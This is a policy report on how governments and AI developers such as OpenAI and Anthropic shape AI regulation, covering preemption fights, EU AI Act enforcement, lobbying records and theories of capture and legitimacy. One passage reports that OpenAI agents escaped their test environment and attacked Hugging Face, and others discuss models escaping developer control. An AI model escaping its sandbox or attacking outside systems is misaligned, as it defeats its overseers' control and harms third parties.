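# Who holds power over AI regulation: governments, AI companies and the legitimacy of lawmaking

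## Legislative authority, private capability and legitimacy

AI regulation is the set of public rules on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some cover general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while others cover a single use, such as software that makes fake nude images of real people. The companies that train the most capable models, known as developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. All five are American and sell across borders, so several governments claim authority over the same product.

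Governments, not developers, hold legislative authority over AI, which is the recognised legal right to make rules that bind everyone in a territory. Developers do have some of the capability to shape those rules, meaning the practical means of affecting what officials enact or enforce. A parliament may have every right to regulate a model but too few engineers to check whether the developer complies. A company may supply the argument that a president puts into an order, or officials may drop a bill without being asked because they fear losing the company's industry.

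### Who can bind a developer in the United States

Congress has the widest authority. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can delegate rule-making powers to agencies. It has used little of this authority on AI models. The strongest federal powers exist only in bills, and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes several of them. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, for instance, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or even internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". After the November 2026 elections the Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds in each chamber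 needed to override a presidential veto, so any AI statute in the next two years probably needs either Donald Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

Agencies can bind companies only where Congress has given them the power to do so. In AI, for example, the Commerce Department uses export controls to decide which advanced chips may go to China. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite. In November it issued an interim rule to close a loophole through which Chinese developers rented computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres.

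The president can instruct the officials who work for him by executive order. The most important one here is the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed in December 2025. In it, he told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and cut those states off from part of a federal broadband fund. He asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state rules that make models alter truthful outputs. He also told two advisers to draft a bill for Congress.

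The AI executive order does not repeal any state law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that Congress can displace state AI laws by statute, but a president generally cannot do so alone, and the order does not claim to. Courts can also review whether an order is a constitutional use of the president's authority, as Sehgal told a workgroup of the Vermont House in *AI Executive Order Presentation* (2026).

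Each tool in the order therefore depends on legal authority outside the order. The task force needs a judge to agree with it. One of its likely arguments rests on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that burden trade between states even where Congress has not legislated. Bullock considers the argument weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court held that state laws generally survive unless they purposefully discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and the AI laws in question mostly treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. Opponents of those laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a challenge where the burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to the local benefit. But the law struck down in *Pike* required growers to pack Arizona cantaloupes in Arizona, and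 the justices expressly distinguished it from safety legislation. Bullock concedes that a state law that burdened outside developers and exempted local ones would likely fail.

Federal agencies' authority to preempt state AI laws is also disputed. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Tech Policy Press opinion article *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* raises the same objection to the FCC, whose remit covers communications providers. Both objections come from opponents of preemption. At the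 end of November 2026, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC would get a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

The funding conditions may affect state legislation more than any of the legal theories, and Bullock sees them as the part of the order with the most potential to do so. The broadband programme is worth $42.45 billion, and he cites an estimate that more than $21 billion of it is in the category the order puts at risk. Losing that money would hurt a small rural state, while California or New York could forgo it and keep enforcing its laws. The federal government is using a financial capability to shape other governments' rules, without any change in legal authority.

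States may legislate on AI where federal law has not displaced their authority. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and 131 enactments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Developers have challenged some of these laws in court. Minnesota banned "nudification" technology from 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, and xAI sued on free-speech grounds five days before the ban took effect. The judge refused to suspend the law. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found the balance of equities weighed heavily in the state's favour, but the case summary in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the main reasons as xAI's three-month delay in suing and the absence of irreparable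 harm. The free-speech question therefore remains open, and xAI has appealed. A court in California also declined to suspend that state's law on disclosing training data while xAI contests it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The effect of a federal AI statute on these state laws would depend on its wording. Federal law can displace state law to different degrees, which is called preemption. Under ordinary conflict preemption, a state rule gives way only where it conflicts with the federal one. Congress can go further and bar states from adding any rules of their own in a given area. Under floor preemption, Congress sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. The FRONTIER Act originally included a bar on new state obligations for developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. In November 2026, one of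 its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed replacing that bar with a floor.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel at which CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, asked for one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave direct conflicts between state and federal law to conflict preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, would give the federal government the catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. *State AG News* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general has asked Congress not to preempt state AI laws at all.

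For a developer, the choice is partly about how many legislatures it has to persuade, which is one under a full federal bar and fifty-one under a federal floor. A floor also requires someone to decide whether a given state law is "more protective" than the federal minimum or merely different from it.

### The European Union

The EU has gone further than the United States in using its legislative authority to create enforceable powers over AI models. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopted in 2024, applies directly across the Union. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

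The Commission can first demand documents and information. If those prove insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model, and under the European Commission's *Article 92* it may ask for technical access, including to source code. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can request that a provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. The Commission can back its requests with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The closest American equivalent to a recall power over a frontier model is the emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

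Within weeks, the AI Office used its mildest enforcement power and sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks.

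The limits of this authority are partly unsettled. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some lawyers hold that the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The companies may well contest that interpretation in court.

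Staffing is a more ordinary limit. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the AI Office has 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. The Act binds Meta, but Meta has not signed the voluntary code of practice that other developers use to show compliance, so the Office needs staff to assess Meta's compliance itself.

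### What a company decides on its own

A developer can make many decisions that matter to the public without anyone's permission, including whether and when to release a model, who gets access, what access costs and what customers may do under the terms of use. When a company does need government permission, it still decides whether to use it. The Commerce Department's licence for chip sales to China, for example, did not oblige Nvidia to sell. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, and that Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip there.

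These decisions bind only people who accept the terms of use, a contract that public courts enforce, though to customers they can look like regulation. A developer can close an account but cannot fine a stranger, and a customer who dislikes the terms can go to a rival. A statute binds everyone in the territory, whether or not they agreed to it, and can override a developer's decisions. Minnesota can forbid a feature that xAI wants to offer, and since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned the same kind of system, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The difference between private terms and law shrinks when customers have no rival to turn to, especially when the customer is a government.

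A company that is free to make a decision alone may not be allowed to make it jointly with its rivals. In September 2026 four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (a newer name for xAI). They allege that the four firms illegally agreed to slow AI development after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging industry-wide cooperation on safety and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs accept that any one company may slow down by itself but object to rivals agreeing to do so, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The claims are untested, but if a court accepts them, developers that want a common limit on the pace of development will need a government to set it or at least allow it. Amodei wrote that such government help would be useful.

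### Three routes of influence

Direct pressure is the easiest route to see. A company or its trade association asks an official for something and gives the official a reason to listen, through lobbying, campaign donations or the prospect of a lawsuit. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a committee hearing in March 2026 and, after the legislature passed it, wrote in May to request a veto. Governor Ned Lamont signed the bill anyway, Broadband Breakfast reports. Evidence of pressure is plentiful in AI policy because lobbyists leave letters and filings behind. These records show what a company wanted, but not whether the pressure changed anything.

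Information gives companies a less visible form of influence. Officials cannot write or enforce rules for systems they do not understand, and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Under Article 92, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal testing and safeguards before asking for access to the model. This is sensible, since the developer ran the tests, but the regulator may hear the developer's account of what it tested, and of what counts as a pass, before examining the model itself. This matters even if the developer is honest. By contrast, CCIA's estimate that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 rests on the association's own assumptions about AI adoption, but any economist can dispute those assumptions in public. Outsiders have far less to work with when the evidence is an unpublished safety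 test.

Structural power works without firms having to request anything. The political scientist Charles Lindblom gave the classic account in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Elected officials need jobs and growth to stay in office, but private firms decide how much to invest, and nobody can order them to invest more. Officials therefore try to anticipate what would discourage investment and avoid doing it. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment for reform, lost investment, comes automatically. With AI, officials fear falling behind militarily as much as economically. In Executive Order 14365, Trump described the country as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and reasoned that, to win it, American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

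That passage fits Lindblom's account well but does not prove it, because companies were also lobbying. Bullock presumes that the order's commerce-clause argument is the one that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, had set out three months earlier. If so, the order also drew on private expertise, and its text alone cannot show how much each kind of influence contributed. A cleaner test of structural power would be a case where officials held back from regulating without any company having lobbied them. Such cases are hard to find, partly because large companies nearly always lobby.

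Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, and Raphael Reinke compared the bank rescues of 2008 in a 2014 article, *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States*. HSBC could refuse the British government's terms because it earned most of its money elsewhere, while the large American banks depended on the American market and had to accept the US government's terms. Structural power therefore depends on which side would lose less if they failed to agree. For an AI developer, that depends on how much of its revenue, computing capacity and staff it could move out of a regulator's reach.

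Culpepper's other refinement, from his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), is that business tends to win on technical questions that voters ignore, because officials defer to its expertise, and loses much of that advantage once voters care. American voters now care about AI. In one exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring note. On Culpepper's account, that should weaken the industry's influence in open votes. It should make much less difference in a closed technical dialogue between a regulator and a developer's testing team.

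### When influence amounts to capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the regulation it is subject to away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as a good that politicians supply and industries buy. The state can give an industry subsidies, fixed prices or barriers against new competitors, and the industry can offer votes and money in return. The industry usually prevails over the public because each firm gains a lot from a favourable rule, while each consumer loses too little to make organising against it worthwhile. Stigler concluded that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit.

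Under a loose definition of regulatory capture, every rule that a company likes looks like capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Someone who alleges capture has to state what the public interest requires, in terms that others can contest. They then have to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry's deliberate efforts were effective enough to be a plausible cause. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the rules still do some net good. Capture can also work by removing rules, which they call corrosive capture.

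Both sides in American AI policy allege regulatory capture, and both have trouble meeting the test for it. A leaked draft of Executive Order 14365 blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for state laws including California's SB 53, which requires developers to adopt safety protocols. Trump dropped the phrase from the final version. According to Bullock, SB 53 requires little more than what every frontier developer already does, so incumbents would seem to gain little by conspiring to pass it. The draft's accusation also failed to identify a public loss or the industry action that caused it.

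The Colorado case raises the opposite charge. xAI sued over the state's AI Act, the Justice Department moved to join the suit, and in May 2026 the state replaced the act with a narrower law before any court had ruled. EPIC said that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast. The change went in a direction that xAI wanted, but whether the old law served the public is disputed. The federal government was also pushing the same way as the company, so the sequence of events doesn't show how much either of them influenced the outcome. Colorado is also a single case, whereas Carpenter and Moss look for a consistent or repeated pattern.

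### What makes authority legitimate

An institution's legal authority and influence don't settle whether people ought to obey it. Normative legitimacy is an authority's right to rule. Sociological legitimacy, the sense Max Weber used, is people's belief that it has that right. A government can have either without the other. Propaganda can convince people that a government has a right to rule when it doesn't, for example, and the public can distrust a fair court. Philosophers disagree about what confers the right, but the distinction is still useful because polls can measure only the belief. Most polls on AI measure neither. Bullock notes that New York's voters overwhelmingly support the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, but people can approve of a policy while thinking that the body that made it had no right to do so.

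Scholars of the European Union distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Fritz Scharpf separated input legitimacy, which comes from who is heard, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the result serves people. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy in a 2013 article, *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*. It comes from how the decision is made: whether officials are accountable, whether outsiders can see what they are doing and whether affected groups can take part. Schmidt argues that input and output legitimacy can trade off, so good results may make up for a weak popular mandate, but that good procedure cannot legitimize a decision that ignores the public or serves it badly. Corrupt or closed procedure can also, in her account, discredit a decision that is otherwise sound.

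Objections to how AI is regulated concern different kinds of legitimacy. EPIC's complaint about preemption by executive action is largely about input and throughput legitimacy, because Congress has the power to displace state law but has not voted to do so. Critics who doubt that about 70 compliance and safety staff can supervise the world's largest developers are worried about output legitimacy. A developer's own safety policy may have high output legitimacy if the model turns out to be safe, but it has almost no input legitimacy because the people it protects had no vote on it. Regulatory capture can damage all three kinds. Structural power is harder to classify, because an official who gives way out of fear for the economy may be doing what voters want.

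### Influence and escape

Evidence about who influences AI law now is poor evidence about what would let a developer escape or override the law. Evidence of a developer's influence can even suggest that it can't do either. A company that hires lobbyists, asks a governor for a veto or appeals against an injunction ruling is acting as if it expects the law to bind it. For example, xAI would have no reason to fight Minnesota in court if it could safely ignore the state.

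In an escape, the Commission might ask a developer to withdraw a model, and the developer might refuse. Officials would still have the legal power to fine it, but they might find that their own ministries and cyber defences depended too heavily on the model for them to insist. In an override, the developer would go further and use its system to force a change in the order itself. Even a long record of lobbying wins would not show that a company could do either.

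## What companies asked for and what governments enacted

Companies and their trade groups have taken public positions on most of the important AI bills since 2024. Comparing those positions with what legislatures passed is a rough way to judge who shapes the rules. It works best when a company's letter, the drafts before and after it, and the legislator's explanation are all public. For California's SB 1047 they are, and they clearly show that a developer changed the bill's text, although the governor still vetoed it.

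### How Anthropic changed SB 1047

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor every year. The version before the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in July 2024 would have let the state's Attorney General sue a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone was harmed. The bill would also have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

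On 23 July Anthropic wrote to the committee that it would support the bill only with amendments. It mainly asked to limit enforcement before harm occurred. The state could still act early if a developer had no protocol, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but otherwise the developer would be held responsible only after harm occurred. Courts would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division and drop a rule requiring cloud providers to screen customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

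Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August. They allowed the Attorney General to seek civil penalties only if harm had occurred or there was an imminent threat to public safety. They also removed the Frontier Model Division and made the quality of the protocol count towards reasonable care. The evidence that these three changes came from Anthropic is about as strong as public records can provide. The company had already requested them, the new text closely matches its requests, and Wiener said that he had accepted several of its proposals.

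The origin of the other amendments is less clear. Wiener replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones and exempted developers who spend less than $10 million adapting someone else's open model. Start-ups and open-source developers had complained loudly about both points. Anthropic didn't get everything it asked for. The bill kept the screening rule for cloud providers and retained a Board of Frontier Models even after dropping the division.

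Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. OpenAI wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill, arguing that frontier AI should be left to the federal government. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it. In his September veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but Newsom's main reason was not the one in its letter, so the veto is weaker evidence of OpenAI's influence than the August amendments are of Anthropic's.

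### The laws that followed in California and New York

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires much less of developers. The largest ones must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The bill has no rule on shutting models down and creates no new liability for harm. A late amendment removed mandatory outside audits. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

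In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea, under which the state may accept compliance with designated federal rules in place of its own incident reporting. That provision may reflect OpenAI's request, but legislators might well have wanted to avoid duplicate reports to two governments anyway.

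New York's RAISE Act changed more sharply, and did so after the legislature passed it in June 2025. The original version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed text dropped the release ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and took much of its wording from California's SB 53. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and added an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

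The industry had fought the original bill, and a political fund backed by AI investors had already targeted its sponsor, Alex Bores. The amendments moved the bill closer to what the industry wanted. Hochul's stated reason for them was to give the country a common benchmark with California. The industry wanted that too, so the texts alone don't show whether the changes came from industry pressure or from her stated aim. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

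California's SB 813 tried another design in 2025. The state would have approved private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection from injury lawsuits. Its chief promoter was Fathom, a nonprofit, and not a developer. AB 1405, a companion idea from another legislator, would have made AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on independence. Neither bill became law in the 2025 session. SB 813 is a reminder that a proposal can be attractive to developers without having come from one. (Whether private auditors should set public rules at all is a separate question of legitimacy.)

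### Delay in Colorado and Brussels

By May 2026, Colorado had replaced its AI Act, which concerned discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring and lending. xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the law, but state officials wanted to change it before then. Governor Jared Polis signed the original in 2024 with published reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They postponed its start date at a special session in August 2025, eight months before xAI sued. The lawsuits may have hurried the replacement or made it narrower.

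In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The pause would have covered high-risk uses, such as software for screening job applicants, and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly refused that month, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. But in November the Commission proposed a package, called the Digital Omnibus, that would delay the high-risk rules.

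The version the EU adopted in 2026 postpones most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. The companies got a delay of 12 to 16 months on half of what they had asked for, but developers of general-purpose models got no comparable delay. The official reason was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, which was true and was also one of the companies' own arguments. The same law added the ban on "nudification" systems, which no company in the July letter had requested.

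### Attempts to displace state law

The industry's largest request in the United States has been for Congress to stop the states from regulating AI. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily share their models with the federal government. House Republicans then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that summer's budget bill. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against it, and that White House officials complained at a meeting about the lobbying.

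The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, a defeat for the companies and trade groups that wanted preemption. But not all 99 senators opposed preemption on principle. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise with his Republican colleague Marsha Blackburn collapsed.

Trump's Executive Order 14365 revived the campaign five months later but could not complete it without Congress or the courts. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA welcomed that framework the same day. CCIA also warned that Connecticut's SB 5 would fragment regulation, but the governor signed the bill.

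*OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces summaries of OpenAI's June 2026 plan for a federal law. The company wanted a framework similar to Illinois' SB 315, a state measure on frontier safety, but it also wanted Congress to preempt every state's laws on the same risks, including Illinois'. It wanted the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models before release, but "not to approve or block deployments".

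### The FRONTIER Act's successive texts

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released in June 2026. Under the draft, states could still regulate how people use AI, but for three years they could not regulate how companies build it. Dean Ball, a former government adviser, had already proposed a similar "learning period" for some kinds of state law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* (October 2025). According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft would require large developers to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would get $300 million over three years.

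The bill the two sponsors introduced on 23 July covered only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations. It barred new state obligations, which gave OpenAI part of what it had wanted in June. But it also gave the Commerce Secretary emergency power to suspend a model, the kind of power OpenAI had asked Congress not to give CAISI.

In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic was privately showing its own draft bill to congressional offices. Under the draft, as described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal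 judge in Washington, D.C., to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft and SB 53 had already used the figures of $1 billion and 50 people to define catastrophic risk, so the court requirement and the bar on other agencies are better signs of what Anthropic wanted. When Anthropic's draft leaked, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable" but judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on the emergency shutdown power and the power to write detailed rules. He also credited Anthropic with better terms for auditors, who would work continuously and see more information. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Bullock's comparison in full.

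Bullock suggested that the weaker powers might be defensible because a president who disliked a particular developer could more easily abuse stronger ones. By October the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

The preemption clause is harder to defend on that ground. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* notes that Anthropic wrote in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority ...". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that Anthropic had always accepted narrow preemption in exchange for a strong federal standard. In his statement, which appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he promised to revise the clause so that states keep a role in setting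 standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law, and Bullock's comparison suggests that it was weaker than the bill already before the House.

In November Trahan moved the FRONTIER Act in the opposite direction, towards floor preemption. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say her rewrite would also require more incident reporting, and disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. She has published a summary of the new version but not its full text.

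None of this coverage links the rewrite to a company's request, but the rules on self-improvement resemble OpenAI's June proposal to give policymakers "ongoing visibility" into it. The new preemption clause conflicts with CCIA's position and Anthropic's October draft, though it fits what Amodei wrote 11 days later. The simplest explanation for the timing is the Democrats' victory in the 3 November elections, which meant Trahan needed fewer Republican votes to get a bill through the House.

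### Reading the record

The table sets each measure beside the main requests that companies and their allies made.

| Measure | Who wanted what | Outcome | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic wanted less enforcement before harm; OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill | Wiener made several of Anthropic's changes; Newsom vetoed the bill | A developer can rewrite clauses without deciding a bill's fate |
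| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI wanted federal or EU compliance to count | Newsom signed it with a narrow version of OpenAI's idea | Developers can live with duties close to their existing practice |
| Ten-year moratorium (2025) | OpenAI had sought relief from state laws; Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Developers were on both sides |
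| Executive Order 14365 (2025) | CCIA and other industry groups wanted one national standard | Trump signed it; state laws stay in force | A friendly president can press states but cannot repeal their laws |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Industry groups opposed the original text | Hochul signed it after cutting penalties and the release ban | The text moved the industry's way, for a reason the governor may have shared |
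| Colorado AI Act (replaced May 2026) | xAI and the Justice Department wanted a court to strike it down | The legislature passed a narrower law before any ruling | State officials had wanted changes before the lawsuits |
| Connecticut SB 5 (2026) | CCIA asked for a veto | The governor signed it | Open opposition can fail outright |
| Illinois SB 315 as a federal model (2026) | OpenAI wanted Congress to adopt something similar and preempt state laws | Congress has done neither | A company can like a state's rules and still oppose state authority |
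| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 session) | Fathom, a nonprofit, promoted SB 813's private certifiers | Neither became law that session | Ideas that suit developers can come from elsewhere |
| EU Digital Omnibus (2026) | More than 40 European companies wanted a two-year pause | High-risk duties moved by 12 to 16 months; model duties did not | A partial match, with late standards as a separate reason |
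| FRONTIER Act (2026) | OpenAI wanted preemption and no power to block; CCIA wanted one rulebook | Still a bill; Trahan's rewrite keeps stricter state laws | Elections can undo a concession to industry |

Companies disagree among themselves, so the rows can't be added up into a single score for "the industry". The Senate's removal of the moratorium, for example, was a win for Anthropic and a loss for the supporters of preemption. Even a single company can take more than one position. Anthropic's October draft and its chief executive's November essay differ on state law, and a comparison that used only one of them would misjudge what the company wanted.

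When a law matches a company's request, that is also weak evidence that the request caused it, since the legislator may already have wanted the same thing. Polis, for example, had doubts about Colorado's act when he signed it, and any European official could see that the standards were late. SB 1047 is stronger evidence of influence because Wiener said whose proposals he had adopted. Few legislators disclose this, and some have good reason not to.

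The larger gap is the bills that nobody introduced. If a legislator drops an idea because she expects the industry to defeat it, or fears that a data centre will go to another state, there is no text or letter to examine. The table can't capture that kind of structural power, so it probably understates companies' influence. Private drafting is almost as hard to detect. The public learned of Anthropic's October bill only because somebody gave it to a reporter.

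### The calls of 30 November 2026

Developers have asked for public oversight for years, usually without much detail. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* argued that decisions about the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but admitted that the company did not yet know how to design it. Anthropic's Amodei was more specific in June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November both OpenAI and Anthropic had suffered serious security incidents, and on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT their leaders published new proposals within hours of each other.

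Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses most of them in detail. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model from the start of training or internal use. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would test the models and could block training runs and releases. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners do.

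The fourth principle is a speed limit that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. Under the fifth, a qualified agency would stop a company from exceeding set capability levels until its safeguards had caught up. Amodei had earlier considered capping the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. No American law now requires a licence to train a model, but Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst, observes that the powers to test and to stop would together come close to requiring one.

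Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his co-founder Greg Brockman were much less specific. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'* reports the essay's two principles. The capability limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Parekh notes that OpenAI named no agency, waiting period or penalty. The essay supports shared limits but leaves open who would make them binding. In June, the company had asked for a federal evaluator that could not block a model.

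Amodei's essay also departs from his company's October draft. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening existing liability, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies" from lawsuits (thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that mainly wanted legal protection from regulation would be unlikely to offer either concession, though both are easy to offer in an essay.

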